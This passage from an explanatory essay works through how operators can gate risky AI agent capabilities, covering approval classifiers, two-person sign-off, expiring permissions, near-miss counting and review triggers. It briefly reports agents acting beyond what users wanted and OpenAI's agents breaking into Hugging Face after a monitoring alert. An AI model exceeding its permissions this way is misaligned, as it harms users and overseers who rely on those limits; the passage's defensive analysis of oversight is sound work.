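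In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That miss rate may be better than a tired person clicking "yes", but it is too high for the classifier to be the only safeguard for a live database. The sandbox is the sounder of the two changes because it doesn't depend on a person or model judging each action correctly. With fewer routine prompts, the operator can also save human approval for the few actions that nobody can undo.

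### Two approvers and an expiry time

Requiring two people to approve switching on a capability is an old way to guard against one person's mistake. If each approver wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests, and their errors are independent, only 1% of bad requests will get both approvals.

However, approvers are rarely independent. If the second person trusts the first and accepts 80% of the bad requests that the first has accepted, 8% of bad requests get through, barely fewer than with one approver. Giving the approvers different jobs helps. At the shop, one engineer could check whether the change is necessary, while the other reads the command and confirms which database it would reach. Neither should be the person who made the request.

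The cost is that two people have to be available. Suppose each engineer answers within ten minutes 90% of the time. A rule that names two engineers then works within ten minutes only 81% of the time, so it nearly doubles the failures to activate, from 10% to 19%. If any two of four engineers can approve, at least two will answer in time with probability

1 − 0.1⁴ − 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 99.6%

So the shop can have two approvers and still get answers faster than it would from one person on call. This again assumes that each person's delay is independent of the others'. An outage of the company's messaging system would delay all four, so they need another way to reach each other.

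An expiry time limits how long a forgotten approval stays usable. If an agent needs access to the live database for two hours a week but has it permanently, it can use it for 168 hours a week, 84 times longer than necessary. A permission that expires after four hours removes nearly all of that excess, but accidents during the task remain as likely as before.

An expiry that is too short will stop a five-hour repair before it finishes, possibly with half the records changed. Staff who must renew every ten minutes will start to approve renewals without reading them. The shop can set the period from its records of past tasks, for example by making it long enough for 95% of them. The agent should get a warning before the expiry so that it can finish or undo its current step.

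Within that period, the agent can still use short-lived logins that a monitor renews. No person has to approve those renewals, so they don't cause fatigue.

### Stating in advance what would change the default

The right default may change within six months. If the people who set it don't write down in advance what would change their minds, they will probably decide whether to change it under pressure, either after an alarming accident or when a large customer complains.

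In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI had defined the Critical level beforehand, so it had a fixed standard for judging that evidence. An operator can likewise define in advance which accidents would justify changing the default.

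The company whose office agent could have internet access can use the break-even figures as triggers for a review. It expected five accidents a year with access on by default. If it expected fewer than 2.95, "on" would become the better choice.

| Evidence | Reason to move towards off | Reason to move towards on |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | One serious accident, or a rate above the set limit | A pilot group stays below the break-even rate |
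| Near misses | They become more common per task | They become rarer, with the same monitoring |
| Wrongly refused work | Few eligible users turn out to need the capability | Lost benefit passes the break-even share |
| Barriers | A test shows that only one barrier was working | A new barrier holds when engineers disable the others |
| Other models | A safer tool can do the same work | Attackers gain the capability, so defenders lose more without it |

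Accident records are hard to use when deciding whether to change the default. While the capability is off by default, the company sees only the 0.2 accidents a year that happen anyway. A year without accidents therefore shows that the restriction works, but gives almost no evidence of what would happen if the company removed it.

To learn that, the company could switch the capability on for a tenth of its staff. At the original rate, this group would average only half an accident a year and have a 61% chance of none. At the break-even rate, that chance would be 74%. A year without accidents is nearly as likely at the original rate as at the break-even rate, so it is weak evidence for changing the default.

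Counting near misses, meaning forbidden actions that only the last barrier stopped, gives an answer sooner. If there are 20 near misses for every accident, we would expect 10 a year in the pilot group at the original rate and about six at the break-even rate. That difference is still small for one year, but counting near misses is far more informative than waiting for an accident. The monitoring has to stay the same, because better monitoring finds more near misses even if the agent hasn't changed.

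Each near miss also matters on its own. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its agents in late June, two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and staff let the test continue. Under a written rule that a forbidden action stops the run until someone explains it, staff would not have had that choice.

An operator should separately count the work it wrongly refuses. Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work even after approval. Its appeals process can identify some of these cases, but only when people appeal, so an operator should also sample users who started an application and never finished it.

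The company should be quicker to switch a capability off than to switch it on. One serious accident can justify switching it off the same day, because the company can switch it back on if the investigation finds an unrelated cause. Switching it on should require a longer record and a new test. A gap between the two triggers also helps. If the company switched access off above three accidents a year and on again below three, chance alone could reverse the default every few months.

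A new model or a new tool should reset the record, given how much the results for Sol and Astra differed.

### When rivals release the same capability

People who want a capability unlocked often point out that attackers can already get it elsewhere. According to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

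This is a good argument about misuse. If 90% of the criminals a lock keeps out would use an equally good open-weight model instead, the lock prevents only about a tenth of the harm it seems to prevent, but it burdens legitimate users just as much.

How soon this happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In December 2025, AISI put the lag at four to eight months across capabilities. If the lag in cyber were six months, the misuse case for restricting a capability released in November would be much weaker by May. A developer could therefore schedule a May review when it launches the restriction. It should test the open-weight models before acting, because a model that matches another on a benchmark may still fail at a long attack on a well-defended system.

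The same argument doesn't work for accidents. If the shop's agent has a one in 1,000 chance of deleting the customer database, it has the same chance after another company releases a model that can also delete databases. The risk comes from the shop's own agent, permissions and settings, which the other company's release doesn't change.

A rival's release can still affect the shop's decision indirectly. If attackers become more capable, the shop's defenders lose more while their own tools are switched off, so the benefit of switching them on grows. Staff may also move to the rival's product and have accidents there. Both are reasons to make the capability easier to obtain, but neither reduces the number of accidents it will cause once it is on.

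Once a capability is widely available, a developer that has used one switch to prevent both misuse and accidents can separate the two purposes. Checking who each customer is may no longer prevent much misuse, so the developer can relax the identity checks and long reviews. It should still keep the capability off until a user switches it on for a named target and a limited time, because those terms prevent accidents.
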